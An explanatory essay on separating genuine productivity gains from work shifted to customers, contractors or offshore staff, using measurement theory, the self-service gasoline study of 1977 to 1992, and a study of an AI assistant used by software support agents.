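# AI productivity gains and shifted costs: how to tell them apart in evidence from firms

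## What output per hour counts and what it leaves out

Productivity is how much people produce from a given amount of inputs. Its most common measure, labor productivity, divides output by hours worked. Over the long run, a country's living standards depend heavily on labor productivity, since people can't keep consuming more without either working longer or producing more per hour. Economists therefore study how every major technology affects it, including, now, generative AI, which is software that produces text, computer code or speech on request. Companies that use such software report that fewer employees answer the same number of customers, or that the same number of programmers write more code. Researchers who run experiments on similar work often find gains too.

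A firm can accurately report higher output per hour without showing why it rose. The job may now take less human time, or it may take about as long as before, with more of it done by people the firm's figures leave out, such as customers working their way through a chatbot, a contractor's staff, or workers in a lower-wage country. Cost-shifting means moving work or its cost to people outside the firm's count without a matching fall in the total work done. Many cases involve both, so it helps to know how much of a gain is saved time and how much is shifted work.

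### Output, hours and inputs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the agency's methods handbook, gives the official US definition of labor productivity: real output divided by hours worked, where "real" means adjusted for price changes. The hours include coffee breaks and time when a machine is down, but not paid vacation. They cover employees, the self-employed, and unpaid family members who help in a family business or on a farm. The agency's quarterly release of the national figures, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), lists the same groups, and neither list includes customers.

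Output is harder to define than hours because firms buy from one another. One measure is value added, which is a firm's sales minus the goods and services it buys from others. Another is gross output, which for most firms is roughly their sales. Adding up value added across all industries gives gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, without counting flour once when the mill sells it and again in the price of bread.

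The choice between gross output and value added matters when a firm outsources work. Take a software company with sales of $1,000,000 a year, 10,000 hours of staff time and $200,000 of purchases. Its gross output is $100 an hour and its value added is $80 an hour. The company then closes its help desk, which used 2,000 of those hours, and pays a contractor $100,000 to run one instead. Sales stay the same, and nobody gets better at answering customers. But staff hours fall to 8,000, so gross output per hour rises 25 percent, to $125. Total value added falls to $700,000, but value added per hour still rises 9 percent, to $87.50.

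The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, describes the same effect in its manual on measuring productivity. Gross output per hour rises with outsourcing, whether or not technology or efficiency has changed. Value added per hour is less sensitive to outsourcing because value added and hours fall together. In the example, it still rises, but by less, because the contractor charges $50 an hour, less than the $80 of value added that the company's average hour produces. If the contractor charged $80 an hour, value added per hour would not rise at all.

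Total factor productivity compares output with all measured inputs together: labor, capital (machines, buildings, software) and, in firm data, purchased energy, materials and services. Statisticians weight the growth of each input by its share of cost, add the results, and subtract the sum from the growth of output. Whatever remains is total factor productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics connects it to labor productivity like this:

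growth in output per hour ≈ growth in total factor productivity + capital's share × growth in capital per hour + labor's share × growth in the skill and experience of the workforce

A company that gives every employee more expensive equipment can raise output per hour without raising total factor productivity. The weakness of total factor productivity is that it is a remainder. According to the OECD, it also picks up changes in how fully firms use their capacity, learning on the job and measurement errors of all kinds. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that a gain from using AI, such as better inventory planning or faster customer service, ends up in this remainder, which tells an economist very little about where the gain came from.

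### Employees' share of the hours

Most company evidence on AI uses output per employee hour, which is the number of issues closed divided by the hours the company pays its own staff for. Finding out whether AI saved human time requires output per total hour, which divides by the hours of everyone who did the work, including customers, contractors and offshore staff.

Let s be employees' share of all the hours worked on the output. Then

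output per employee hour = output per total hour ÷ s

This is true by definition. If employees do all the work, s is 1 and the two measures are equal. If s drops from 1 to 0.5, output per employee hour doubles even if output and total hours stay the same.

Suppose a help desk resolves 1,000 issues a month, and then installs an AI system that customers must go through first.

| | Before | After | Change |
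|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Employee hours | 500 | 300 | −40% |
| Customer hours | 250 | 400 | +60% |
| Total hours | 750 | 700 | −7% |
| Employees' share, s | 0.67 | 0.43 | −36% |
| Output per employee hour | 2.00 | 3.33 | +67% |
| Output per total hour | 1.33 | 1.43 | +7% |

The company can truthfully announce a 67 percent gain, but of the 200 hours cut from its payroll, 150 shifted to customers and only 50 were saved. The company's figure would still be 67 percent if customers had needed 450 hours instead of 400, which would have left total time unchanged, or more than 450, which would have increased it.

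The help desk example is invented, but economists have measured a fall in s among American manufacturers. In *Outsourcing to Staffing Services* (2007), Dey, Houseman and Polivka studied factories that fill jobs through staffing agencies. Agency workers often work on the same factory floor and under the same supervisors as the factory's own employees, but official surveys record them as the agency's employees, and productivity statistics treat their work as a service the factory buys. The number of agency workers in manufacturing rose from about 419,000 in 1989, equal to 2.3 percent of the manufacturers' own workforce, to over 1.4 million in 2000, equal to 8.2 percent.

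With headcount in place of hours, the formula can be applied to those two percentages. Direct employees' share, s, fell from 0.978 to 0.924 over eleven years, which by itself should have raised measured productivity by nearly 6 percent, or about half a percent a year. Dey and colleagues estimate the distortion at 0.5 percentage points a year, which is 14 percent of the measured growth in manufacturing labor productivity. The distortion can also make measured growth too low. In the 2001 downturn, manufacturers let agency workers go first, so s rose and measured productivity growth was 1.2 percentage points too low.

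### Contractors, suppliers abroad and the national count

National statistics cover many of the people whom a single firm's figures leave out. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Effect of Outsourcing and Offshoring on BLS Productivity Measures* (2004), domestic outsourcing has little effect on the totals for American business. The contractor's hours and value added replace the client's.

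Offshoring means having work done in another country, by the firm's own staff there or by a supplier. The national count of hours worked then excludes those hours. National output should exclude the work too, since GDP leaves out imports, but only if statisticians have the import's price right, and often they don't. If both are excluded, output per hour changes only if the offshored work was more or less productive than the work that stayed. Low-productivity work is probably more likely to leave, which would raise the average, though the agency expected that effect to be modest.

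| Who takes over the work | In the firm's count of hours? | In the nation's count of hours? | National output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor in the same country | No | Yes, under the contractor | Little change |
| A supplier abroad | No | No | Should fall, as the work is now an import |
| The firm's own staff abroad | Only if the firm counts staff worldwide | No | Should fall, for the same reason |
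| Household customers | No | No | Their time has no entry |

One official series, the quarterly US figures for manufacturing, is more like a company report because it includes purchased inputs in output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has used the example of a computer maker that replaces its American call center with a foreign one. The value of the computers stays the same, American hours fall, and output per hour rises.

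It then examined whether such substitution could explain the faster productivity growth of the 1990s, and concluded that it could not. Growth in purchased materials and business services relative to hours contributed 1.4 of the 2.5 percentage points of yearly growth in manufacturing labor productivity from 1973 to 1990, but only 0.9 of 4.1 points from 1995 to 2000. This is decent evidence that substitution did not cause the acceleration. The figures also show that purchased inputs accounted for more than half of the growth in the earlier period. However, buying more steel per worker is not really cost-shifting, and the data could not separate foreign suppliers from domestic ones.

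### The price of an hour

Offshoring can also cut costs through lower wages alone. Suppose a company moves 100 hours of work from an employee who costs $40 an hour to a contractor's worker who costs $10 an hour and is just as fast. The cost falls by 75 percent, from $4,000 to $1,000, but the work still takes 100 hours, so output per total hour does not change.

Houseman (2008), in *Outsourcing and Offshoring*, compares outsourcing with a pay cut. If a manufacturer lowers its own employees' wages and changes nothing else, measured productivity correctly stays the same. If it saves the same amount by hiring a contractor, the labor becomes a "purchased service". Price statistics track changes within a category, so they do not capture the drop in price between the two categories. The smaller bill then counts as less input.

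Total factor productivity is supposed to account for purchased services, but it fails here too. Suppose the company's costs totaled $10,000 before the switch. Replacing 100 hours at $40 with 100 hours at $10 makes its inputs, valued at constant prices, appear to fall to $7,000. Output is the same, so total factor productivity appears to rise by 43 percent, even though production still takes as many hours of work and as many machines as before.

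Cheap labor may be cheap because it produces less, but Houseman takes the growth of outsourcing as evidence that lower productivity doesn't fully offset the lower price. If the $10 worker needed 400 hours for the job, it would be accurate to count each of those hours in the statistics as a quarter of a $40 hour. But the job would then cost $4,000 again, and the company would have had no reason to move it. This reasoning seems right, though it doesn't show how much of a given wage gap lower productivity offsets.

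The company saves money either way. Houseman (2006), in *Outsourcing, Offshoring, and Productivity Measurement in U.S. Manufacturing*, explains that the source of the saving still matters because a better-educated workforce, new equipment and cheap foreign labor spread their benefits differently among workers and firms. Savings from moving work to cheaper labor are also limited, because once the work has gone to the $10 worker, the company can't cut the same $30 from its costs again next year.

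### Customers and the production boundary

Work that moves to customers drops out of GDP. Coyle's *Do-it-yourself digital* sets out the international rules for the production boundary, which separates the activities that GDP counts from those it doesn't. GDP counts goods and services produced for others, and goods that households make for themselves, such as vegetables they grow and eat. It also counts the services of paid domestic staff and the housing that homeowners in effect provide to themselves, for which statisticians estimate a rent. It excludes other services that households perform for their own use. An OECD report on unpaid household activities in the G7 countries lists cooking, child care, cleaning and repairs among the exclusions.

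The rules give three reasons for leaving household services out of GDP: they have limited effects on the rest of the economy, they yield no tax, and they have no market price. Coyle finds the first reason hard to reconcile with history, because much household work moved into the market in the second half of the twentieth century. She argues that digital technology has started to move some of it back. GDP records the money people spend on a service, but not the time they spend producing or consuming it.

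Output per hour leaves out unpaid household work. *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman 2026) adds this work to US GDP and estimates that it made up 16 percent of the extended total in 2024, and 30 percent of extended consumer spending. Shopping alone came to $489 billion. The paper counts an activity as work if someone outside the household could have done it, so sorting out a wrong bill counts but watching a film does not. These totals cover the whole household sector and don't measure how much work any company has passed to its customers. Coyle notes that statistical agencies don't collect the data needed to measure such shifts. The shifts have a long history, and one well-measured case is American drivers starting to pump their own gasoline.

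The blank in the table above applies to households. When the customer is another business, the national count includes its employees' extra hours under that business, and only the seller's figures look better than they should.

When households take over work from companies, measured national productivity can rise or fall. If a company charges the same price for the same recorded service while customers do part of the work, output holds steady, paid hours fall and productivity rises. If customers stop buying the service and do the whole job themselves, both the fee and the paid hours drop out of the accounts. Coyle argues that this second pattern may have held down measured growth in recent decades, because some of the fastest improvements took place in people's homes. National statistics can therefore understate progress even when some companies look too productive because their customers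 do more of the work. Coyle and Poquiz expect AI to move the boundary between paid and household work further, and suggest that statisticians track the time needed per unit of output.

### Five questions to ask of a reported gain

1. Is the output complete? A closed issue may not be a solved one. In the help-desk example, if none of the 1,000 issues came back before the AI system and 67 of them come back unsolved afterwards, the whole 7 percent gain per total hour is gone. One check is the repeat contact rate, the share of customer contacts followed by another contact about the same problem within a set time. For software the equivalent is whether the new code works and stays in use.

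2. Whose hours are counted? A fall in headcount may cover direct employees only, or a single department whose work now lands on another. Sometimes a report converts work into full-time equivalents (the number of full-time workers it would take), and then it matters whether those workers were ever on the company's own payroll.

3. Are purchased services subtracted? The fees of contractors and offshore suppliers belong here, and so does the AI itself when a company rents it. According to Coyle and Poquiz, statistical agencies do not yet collect data on which AI services firms buy. Surveys typically ask whether a firm uses AI and leave out how much it spends.

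4. What happened to customers' time? Andreassen, a professor emeritus at the Norwegian School of Economics, objects that current figures on AI and productivity give no information about work shifted to customers. He proposes to set customers' effort, including mental and emotional effort, and the value they receive beside the company's own costs and gains. The proposal is a framework for measurement and gives no estimate of how much work has moved. For most purposes minutes per solved problem, waiting included, would already be a big improvement.

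5. Did hours fall, or only the price of an hour? A cost saving can't answer this. It takes a count of hours on both sides of the change, including those of whoever does the work now.

A company that can't answer the fourth question may still have made a real gain, but outsiders won't know its size.

### When shifting leaves people better off

Work that moves to customers can save everybody time. Coyle takes an example from the economist Gary Becker. When safety razors and electric razors arrived, men began shaving at home instead of walking to the barbershop and waiting in line. In the formula, s for shaves went to zero. Barbers' recorded productivity did not rise, but a shave took far less time overall. A customer who resets a password in one minute at midnight, instead of waiting on the phone the next morning, saves time in the same way.

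Lower prices may also compensate customers for the extra work. Suppose the staff at the imaginary help desk cost $30 an hour. Cutting 200 hours saves $6,000, or $6 for each of the 1,000 issues, while the average customer spends nine more minutes. If the company passes the whole saving on, customers receive the equivalent of $40 an hour, tax free, for their time. Many people would accept that. Whether the company passes the saving on depends on how much competition it faces, and the nine-minute average could easily come from a few customers who lose several hours while many lose no time.

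Some people like serving themselves, perhaps because they dislike phone calls. An hour they spend doing so is less of a burden than an hour spent by someone who wanted to talk to a person and couldn't find the number.

This makes an unpaid hour hard to value. Coyle lists three methods: apply a market wage, use the value of what the person gave up to do the work, or use the market price of a similar service. The choice of method can change whether the new help desk appears worthwhile. At a market wage of $15, the customers' extra 150 hours cost $2,250, well below the $6,000 the company saved, so the change is clearly worthwhile. If the customers gave up paid work at $50 an hour, the same hours cost $7,500, which exceeds the saving even though total hours fell. A retired customer has no wage to look up, and someone who waits for a chatbot's reply while cooking dinner has given up only part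 of the hour. Coyle and Poquiz add that pricing household work at a hired worker's wage assumes human effort produces most of its value, which becomes less plausible as machines do more of the chores.

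## Gas stations, 1977 to 1992: measuring the work customers took over

In the 1960s, attendants filled the tank for nearly all American drivers. By the early 1990s, most drivers did it themselves. Over the same decades, gas stations appeared to be among the most improved businesses in American retailing. Oi (1992), in *Productivity in the Distributive Trades*, reported that their output per hour grew 4.0 percent a year from 1963 to 1987, compared with less than 1 percent for food stores. Herman (1981), in *Productivity slows or drops in 1979 in more than half of industries*, reported growth of 4.7 percent a year from 1974 to 1979, the highest rate of any retail or service industry on the official list.

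*Self-Service Gasoline Stations* (1950), from the American Society of Planning Officials, says that at such stations "the customers do the work". That is closer to what happened than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' description of self-service as one of the industry's "major breakthroughs in automation", since someone still had to pump the gas by hand.

In *Customer-Employee Substitution* (2017), the US Census Bureau economists Basker, Foster and Klimek estimated how much of the work at gas stations customers took over. They use the title phrase for any case in which a customer takes over a task from a paid employee. Unlike automation, which reduces the labor a task takes, customer-employee substitution replaces labor that statisticians observe with labor they don't.

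### A census that counted gallons

In 1950 the United States had about 200 self-service stations, most of them in California, and at least 14 states had banned them, mainly because of the risk of fire. Johnson and Romeo (2000) report in *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* that 23 states had bans in 1968, but only New Jersey and Oregon still did in 1992. The share of gas stations with at least some self-service rose from 8 percent in 1972 to 38 percent in 1977 and 80 percent in 1992. Basker and colleagues think the oil shocks of 1974 and 1979 helped, because expensive gasoline made drivers more interested in a discount. Labor costs probably mattered too, since stations adopted more self-service where the minimum wage was higher.

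The study's data come from the Census Bureau's Census of Retail Trade for 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992. In each of those years, stations reported how many gallons they had sold at full-service and self-service pumps, how many pumps of each kind they had, and how much they earned from groceries, repairs and other sidelines. The study uses 152,700 of these reports, covering about a third of American gas stations in each census year. These stations are somewhat larger than average.

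Few other retail data are as good as those for gas stations, which measure output in gallons, regardless of whether an attendant or the customer pumps the gas. Most shops report only revenue, which rises and falls with prices.

### From gallons to attendants

In the production model, each fill-up needs a car, a pump and someone's labor at the same place for a fixed number of minutes, and more of one can't make up for less of another. Full service and self-service differ only in how much of the labor the station has to pay for.

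The census recorded each station's total employment but not how many of those employees were attendants. Basker and colleagues therefore inferred the number from how employment varied with gallons sold:

employees = fixed staff + a × (full-service gallons ÷ 278,460) + b × (self-service gallons ÷ 278,460)

One attendant who never waited for a car could pump 278,460 gallons a year, assuming a 34-hour week and fill-ups of four minutes and 10.5 gallons each. In the equation, a and b are the numbers of attendants a station actually employed for that many gallons, with and without full service. The equation also controls for convenience stores, repair work, ownership, state and year, and it compares each station with itself over time.

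Station owners often rounded the gallons they reported. About 30 percent of the figures were divisible by 100, compared with the 1 percent expected by chance. Random error like this pulls both estimates toward zero, so the economists predicted gallons from the number of pumps and used those predictions instead.

The preferred estimates are 1.579 for a and 1.217 for b. At these values, a station selling 700,000 gallons a year would need four attendants with full service and three with self-service, because customers do the fourth attendant's work.

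The saving of about a quarter depends heavily on the method. Estimates range from 20 to 53 percent across the eight versions of the equation that correct for rounding. The two lowest, including the preferred one, come from the versions that compare each station with itself. These are more believable because they remove lasting differences between stations that chose different kinds of service.

### How far the productivity figures were off

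To see how self-service affected measured productivity, Basker and colleagues calculated gallons per employee twice, first in the ordinary way and then counting each self-service gallon as 0.77 of a gallon, because employees supplied only 77 percent of the labor for it. They call the second measure output per worker, customers included. They limited the comparison to stations that had no convenience store or repair shop and faced no ban on self-service.

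In 1977 output per employee was 7.5 percent above output per worker. By 1992, with far more gasoline going through self-service pumps, the gap was 20 percent. The economists subtract the first gap from the second and conclude that the switch to self-service inflated measured productivity by 12.5 percent, or roughly 0.8 percent a year.

Official productivity at gas stations grew about 4 percent a year, so self-service would account for about a fifth of that growth. The comparison is rough because the official series covers different years and measures sales adjusted for prices. Still, most of the growth must have had other causes. One may be station size, since the average station sold more gasoline and Oi shows that large retailers can keep their staff busier than small ones.

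The distortion also had a limit. If drivers pumped every gallon themselves, the employees' share of the work (s in the earlier formula) would be 0.77 and the gap would be 30 percent. Neither could change further, so self-service would add nothing more to measured growth.

Employment at all places selling gasoline rose from about 721,000 in 1977 to 817,000 in 1992 despite the switch to self-service, as stations added convenience stores and stayed open longer.

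### Places that banned self-service

New Jersey banned self-service in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, and a few towns in Massachusetts and New York also had bans. These places give some idea of what would have happened to productivity if attendants had kept pumping gas. Self-service pumps made up less than 5 percent of pumps there, compared with 70 percent elsewhere over the whole period.

Stations sold more gallons per employee where drivers could serve themselves, even among stations that sold only gasoline. Nationally, the share of gas-station workers who called themselves attendants fell from about 46 percent in 1979 to 27 percent in 1992. In New Jersey and Oregon, it rose from 43 percent to 60 percent over the same period, though the sample for those two states is small.

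State bans on self-service are an imperfect experiment because they affect more than who pumps the gas. Johnson and Romeo find that the two bans also slowed the spread of convenience stores and raised retail margins by 3 to 5 cents a gallon. Looking only at stations without stores removes part of this problem, but it can't show whether, without the ban, New Jersey's stations would have grown as large as those elsewhere.

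Oregon later provided a cleaner test by lifting its ban on self-service in 2018 only in counties with fewer than 40,000 people. Melo (2024), in *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices*, compared price changes in those counties with price changes elsewhere and found that self-service lowered prices by 4.4 cents a gallon. He didn't study labor, but the same design would work for labor hours.

### Why prices corrected little of the error

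Economists usually measure retail productivity as revenue per employee, which could in principle correct for the work shifted to customers without further adjustment. Self-service gasoline is cheaper, so a station that switches to it has fewer employees but also earns less revenue per gallon. Full service takes about 1.3 times as much labor as self-service. If its price were also 30 percent higher, switching would leave revenue per employee about the same.

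Full-service gasoline cost about 7 percent more than self-service. Basker and colleagues worked this out from a change in a volunteer price survey, whose organizers told the volunteers at the start of 1982 to record self-service prices instead of full-service ones. If full service took 1.3 times as much labor per gallon, revenue per employee would still rise by about 21 percent at a station that switched completely to self-service, despite the lower price. Drivers mostly pay for fuel, so even a generous discount for doing the work themselves makes little difference to the price of a gallon.

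The self-service discount was larger than the wages it replaced. When a station offering both kinds of service switched a typical pump to self-service, it gave up between $5,740 and $10,740 a year in higher prices and saved only $1,680 in pay (in 1992 dollars). Basker and colleagues take this as a sign that stations were overcharging drivers who insisted on full service.

Oregon has since ruled out even this partial correction in its larger counties. A newer law lets stations there make up to half their pumps self-service, but according to Missoula Current's *Self-serve gas comes to Oregon’s big cities*, they must charge the same price at both kinds of pump.

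### Is a driver's labor worth an attendant's?

Some of the gain was real, because self-service eliminated attendants' waiting time without shifting it to customers. Cars arrive at random, so a full-service station has to pay attendants to wait between them, while self-service drivers are there only when their own cars are. According to the study's figures, the average pump was in use for only about two hours a day, and full-service stations paid for nearly 1.6 hours of attendants' time per hour of refueling.

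Basker and colleagues acknowledge this gain, but their estimates don't include it. They assume a steady flow of cars, and their 0.77 adjustment counts all the labor cut from the payroll as work customers took over. These assumptions make output per worker the same before and after the switch. If the fourth attendant spent half the day waiting for cars, the adjustment overstates how much work customers took over.

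Basker and colleagues did not time the drivers, but their assumptions allow a rough check. A station that sells 700,000 gallons a year handles about 66,700 fill-ups, and one attendant works 1,768 hours a year. Each driver would have to contribute about 1.6 minutes per fill-up for the customers' labor to equal the fourth attendant's. Refueling takes longer than that. A study from the late 1990s, which they cite, found a median of three minutes, and they allow four to cover payment and checks on the car. The table shows how the result changes with the minutes counted as work. Staff hours fall from 7,072 to 5,304 in every row.

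| Driver's time counted per fill-up | Customer hours a year | Total hours after the switch | Change in output per total hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,304 | +33% |
| 1.6 minutes (equal to the fourth attendant) | 1,768 | 7,072 | 0% |
| 3 minutes | 3,333 | 8,637 | −18% |
| 4 minutes | 4,444 | 9,748 | −27% |

There is a good case for the first row. Drivers at full-service pumps had to wait in their cars anyway, so self-service took hardly any extra time, though it did require effort and, in bad weather, some discomfort. The human time saved is therefore probably closer to the first row than to the last, which would make 12.5 percent too high an estimate of the error. Customers may still have taken on a larger share of the work itself than the study allows.

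Part of the old service also disappeared. Attendants used to check the oil and belts and repair flat tires, and measuring output in gallons misses this work. Cars came to need fewer such checks, so drivers lost less than this list suggests.

### Data for a similar study of AI

To use the same method for AI customer service, researchers would first need to count solved problems by whether the AI, an employee or both handled them. This count corresponds to gallons by service level, but it is harder to get right. Companies tend to give the easy problems to the AI, so a problem it solves may not be equivalent to one an employee solves. The records would also have to include the type of problem and whether the customer came back with it.

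The researchers would also need staff hours, contractors' included, for many teams or sites, starting before the AI arrived.

The gas-station study had no data on how much time customers spent, and that time matters more for AI. Drivers spend about the same time at self-service and full-service pumps, but a customer using a chatbot can get an answer in seconds or spend an afternoon without getting one. National time diaries aren't detailed enough to measure this. Mandel (2017) used one to show that Americans spent about 4.5 hours a week on shopping and related travel, but that total can't be matched to one company's customers. Chat software records when each message arrives, so companies could measure most of the time their customers spend getting help themselves.

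The last requirement is a comparison group that went without the AI for reasons unrelated to how well it would have worked there. A law that guaranteed customers a human agent in some states could create one. A company could also create one by introducing the system in some regions a year before others, as long as it didn't start with the regions where the problems were easiest.

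## AI assistance for support agents at a software company

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the first large study of generative AI in a real workplace, compared customer-support agents who had an AI assistant with agents who did the same job in the same months without it. The agents worked for a large American company that sells business software to small firms. The study found that those with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour.

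The customers are mostly small-business owners who write in by chat about payroll, taxes or accounts they can't log into. A chat takes about 40 minutes, and most of that goes into working out what is wrong.

The assistant ran on GPT-3, a language model released by OpenAI in 2020. Its supplier trained it further on the company's past chats, labeled by how long they took and whether they solved the problem, and gave extra weight to the chats of the best agents. During a chat, it showed the agent, but not the customer, suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it, and on average they followed 38 percent of the suggestions. When the tool had too little training data on a topic, it offered nothing.

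The data cover 5,172 agents and 3 million chats from September 2019 to June 2021, and 1,636 of the agents used the tool. About 89 percent of all agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. Some were employees of the company and the rest worked for four outsourcing firms. The study includes the hours of both employees and outsourced agents.

### A rollout in stages

Most of the agents who got the tool started using it in the fall of 2020 or the following winter. Two trainers from the supplier ran all the introductory sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of places, so members of the same team started in different months. On average, 5 percent of a team had the tool in October 2020, and 70 percent had it by January 2021.

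Economists call this a staggered rollout. In any month, they can compare agents who already have the tool with agents who don't. This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment because managers chose who went first, and they seem to have favored strong agents. Agents who later got the tool were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, against 1.7 for those who never got it. With the tool, they resolved 2.5. Comparing users with non-users would therefore attribute a 47 percent gain to the AI. Comparing users before and after they got the tool would give 25 percent, but agents also get better with practice.

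Brynjolfsson and colleagues used difference-in-differences. They took the change in each agent's performance after the tool arrived and subtracted the change among agents without it over the same months. This removes lasting differences between agents and anything that affects everyone, such as tax season. The estimated gain was 0.47 issues an hour when they adjusted only for month and location. It fell to 0.37 when they compared each agent with their own earlier performance, and to 0.30 when they also adjusted for months of experience. The last figure is the 15 percent gain, relative to 1.97 issues an hour before the AI.

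The method still fails if managers picked agents who were about to improve anyway. To check for this, the economists replaced each agent's own starting date with the date the first person on the team started, which depends less on that agent's prospects. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 issues an hour. The company had also run a small pilot in August 2020, randomly giving the tool to about half of some 50 agents. It kept no usable record of the other half, so the economists compared 22 pilot users with all agents who didn't yet have the tool. They found a gain of 0.20 issues an hour, or about 10 percent.

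Four newer difference-in-differences methods gave gains of 0.22 to 0.58, or 11 to 29 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the results similar. All four are positive, but they vary widely, so the size of the gain is less certain than its existence. The 15 percent estimate also gives every agent equal weight in every month. Weighted by the number of chats, the gain is about 10 percent, which is probably closer to the company's overall gain.

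### Shorter chats and more of them

An agent's output is the number of chats per hour times the share that end with the problem solved. Before the AI, this was 2.4 × 0.82, or 1.97 solved problems per hour.

Nearly all of the gain came from agents handling 15 percent more chats. The average chat had taken 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes shorter, which alone would let an agent handle about 9 percent more chats. The other 5 percent or so must come from agents keeping more chats open at once or spending less time idle between them. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance. The margin of error makes a fall of more than about half a point unlikely, so agents don't seem to have sped up by leaving more problems unsolved.

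The 9 percent figure is safer because shifting chats from one agent to another can't make them shorter. The company sends each chat to whichever agent is free, so a faster agent may take chats that a colleague without the tool would have handled. The colleague's count then falls, and the difference between the two agents' counts overstates the gain.

Handling more chats at once may also make each hour more tiring. If so, it didn't lead more agents to quit. Among agents in their first six months, those with the tool were about 40 percent less likely to leave. This evidence is weaker than the rest, since managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay.

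### Beginners gained most

The economists ranked agents by speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction. The bottom fifth gained 36 percent, and the top fifth gained almost nothing. Less experienced agents also gained more. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour with the tool, while those with more than a year on the job saw no clear change. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

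The likely reason is that the tool passed on the habits of the best agents. It helped most with moderately rare problems, shortening chats by 14 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the most common problems, which even new agents know how to handle. When the tool was down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it, although outages were rare and these estimates are noisy.

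Among the top fifth of agents, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly. These agents followed more of the AI's suggestions over time, perhaps because accepting an adequate answer is easier than writing a better one.

### Time spent by customers, managers and top agents

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not set out to measure customers' time, but the length of a chat largely does so, since the customer has to be there too. With their figures, and the share of problems solved held at 82 percent, the time behind each solved problem can be split like this:

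| | Before | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent minutes per solved problem | 30.5 | 26.4 | −13% |
| Customer minutes per solved problem | 52.4 | 47.9 | −9% |
| Total minutes | 82.9 | 74.4 | −10% |
| Agents' share of the time, s | 0.37 | 0.36 | −3% |
| Problems solved per agent hour | 1.97 | 2.27 | +15% |
| Problems solved per total hour | 0.72 | 0.81 | +11% |

Each agent serves several customers at once, so customers spend more total time in chats than agents do. The agents' share of the combined time barely changes, so most of the 15 percent gain remains when customers' time is included. If only the shorter chats count as a gain, agents and customers each save about 9 percent of their time, and the agents' share doesn't change at all. Because the customers are businesses, national statistics also count the minutes they save.

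Nobody measured how long customers spent searching help pages, waiting for an agent or carrying out the fix afterwards. But the tool added no step between the customer and the agent, so there's no obvious reason for these times to have grown.

The evidence only partly covers repeat contacts. The company uses an algorithm to judge whether a problem was solved, based on the text of the chat and the customer's later contacts, so a problem that comes back should lower the resolution score. But the economists don't report a repeat contact rate, and the outsourcing firms didn't collect resolution scores for all their agents.

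Other signs suggest that customers were no worse off. The company asks a random sample of customers whether they would recommend the agent, and subtracts the share who wouldn't from the share who would. This score stayed at about 80. The tone of customers' messages improved by half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager fell by 0.9 percentage points, almost a quarter of the sample average of 3.8 percent. The economists also mention a starting rate of about 6 percent, which would make the fall nearer 15 percent. They had no data on how many chats went to managers or on managers' hours, but the fall in requests makes it unlikely that agents got faster by passing hard cases to them.

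The top agents' contribution to the tool is harder to classify. Their ordinary chats served as training data, so contributing it took them no extra time. The study measures how many problems they solved but not the value of the data, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for it. According to one manager they interviewed, skilled agents in some contact centers already spend time reviewing the AI's suggestions and writing better ones, which would count toward the total labor the tool requires.

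The number of problems solved per hour also doesn't account for the price of the AI. The economists describe the AI as costly at the time but don't give a figure. An agent with the tool does in one hour what would take 1.15 hours without it, so the company saves money only if the tool costs less than 15 percent of an agent's hourly cost. For an agent who costs $10 an hour, the tool would have to cost less than $1.50 an hour.

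### Offshore agents and better English

The work was already offshore before the AI arrived, so cheap foreign labor doesn't explain this gain. The study compares an agent in the Philippines with the same agent a few months earlier, when pay was roughly the same but each problem took longer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work, close to the 13 percent in the table. They couldn't observe whether it cut hours. Better support might also lead more customers to ask for help.

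The tool could, however, make it easier to move more work abroad. The economists had another language model, Google's Gemini, rate from 1 to 5 how much agents' writing read like a native speaker's American English. The tool raised the rating by 0.25 points for agents in the Philippines and by 0.16 for those in the United States. Ratings were already high, with the middle half of agents between about 4.3 and 4.7, so an increase of 0.25 is large. Part of the increase comes from agents sending the tool's wording as their own, but that makes no difference to a customer.

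Companies often keep support jobs in the United States partly for the workers' English. As that advantage shrinks, lower wages abroad become a stronger reason to move the jobs. The study has no evidence that the company moved any jobs for this reason, but another company easily could, and its accounts would then mix savings from AI with savings from lower wages. Suppose American staff do 100 hours of support work at $40 an hour, which costs $4,000. With a tool like this one, the work takes 87 hours, which cost $870 at $10 an hour abroad. The company saves $3,130 and could credit all of it to AI, although the tool would have saved only $520 if the work had stayed in the United States.

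More capable AI might also push trade the other way. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* summarizes a model by the economists Ide and Talamas in which the result depends on what the AI can do. If it can do only routine work, it takes over some of that work in poorer countries, and the most capable people there move on to harder problems. If it can solve hard problems, rich countries specialize even more in solving them and need more routine work from abroad. The software company's assistant fits neither case well, since it couldn't do the job without an agent.

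### A stronger model and other support centers

GPT-3 came out two years before ChatGPT and is very weak by current standards, so the 15 percent productivity gain measured with it is a poor guide to what today's models can do for a support agent. Companies can also now let AI answer customers directly, as the payments company Klarna does. When no agent is involved, we can be much less sure that customers aren't losing time.

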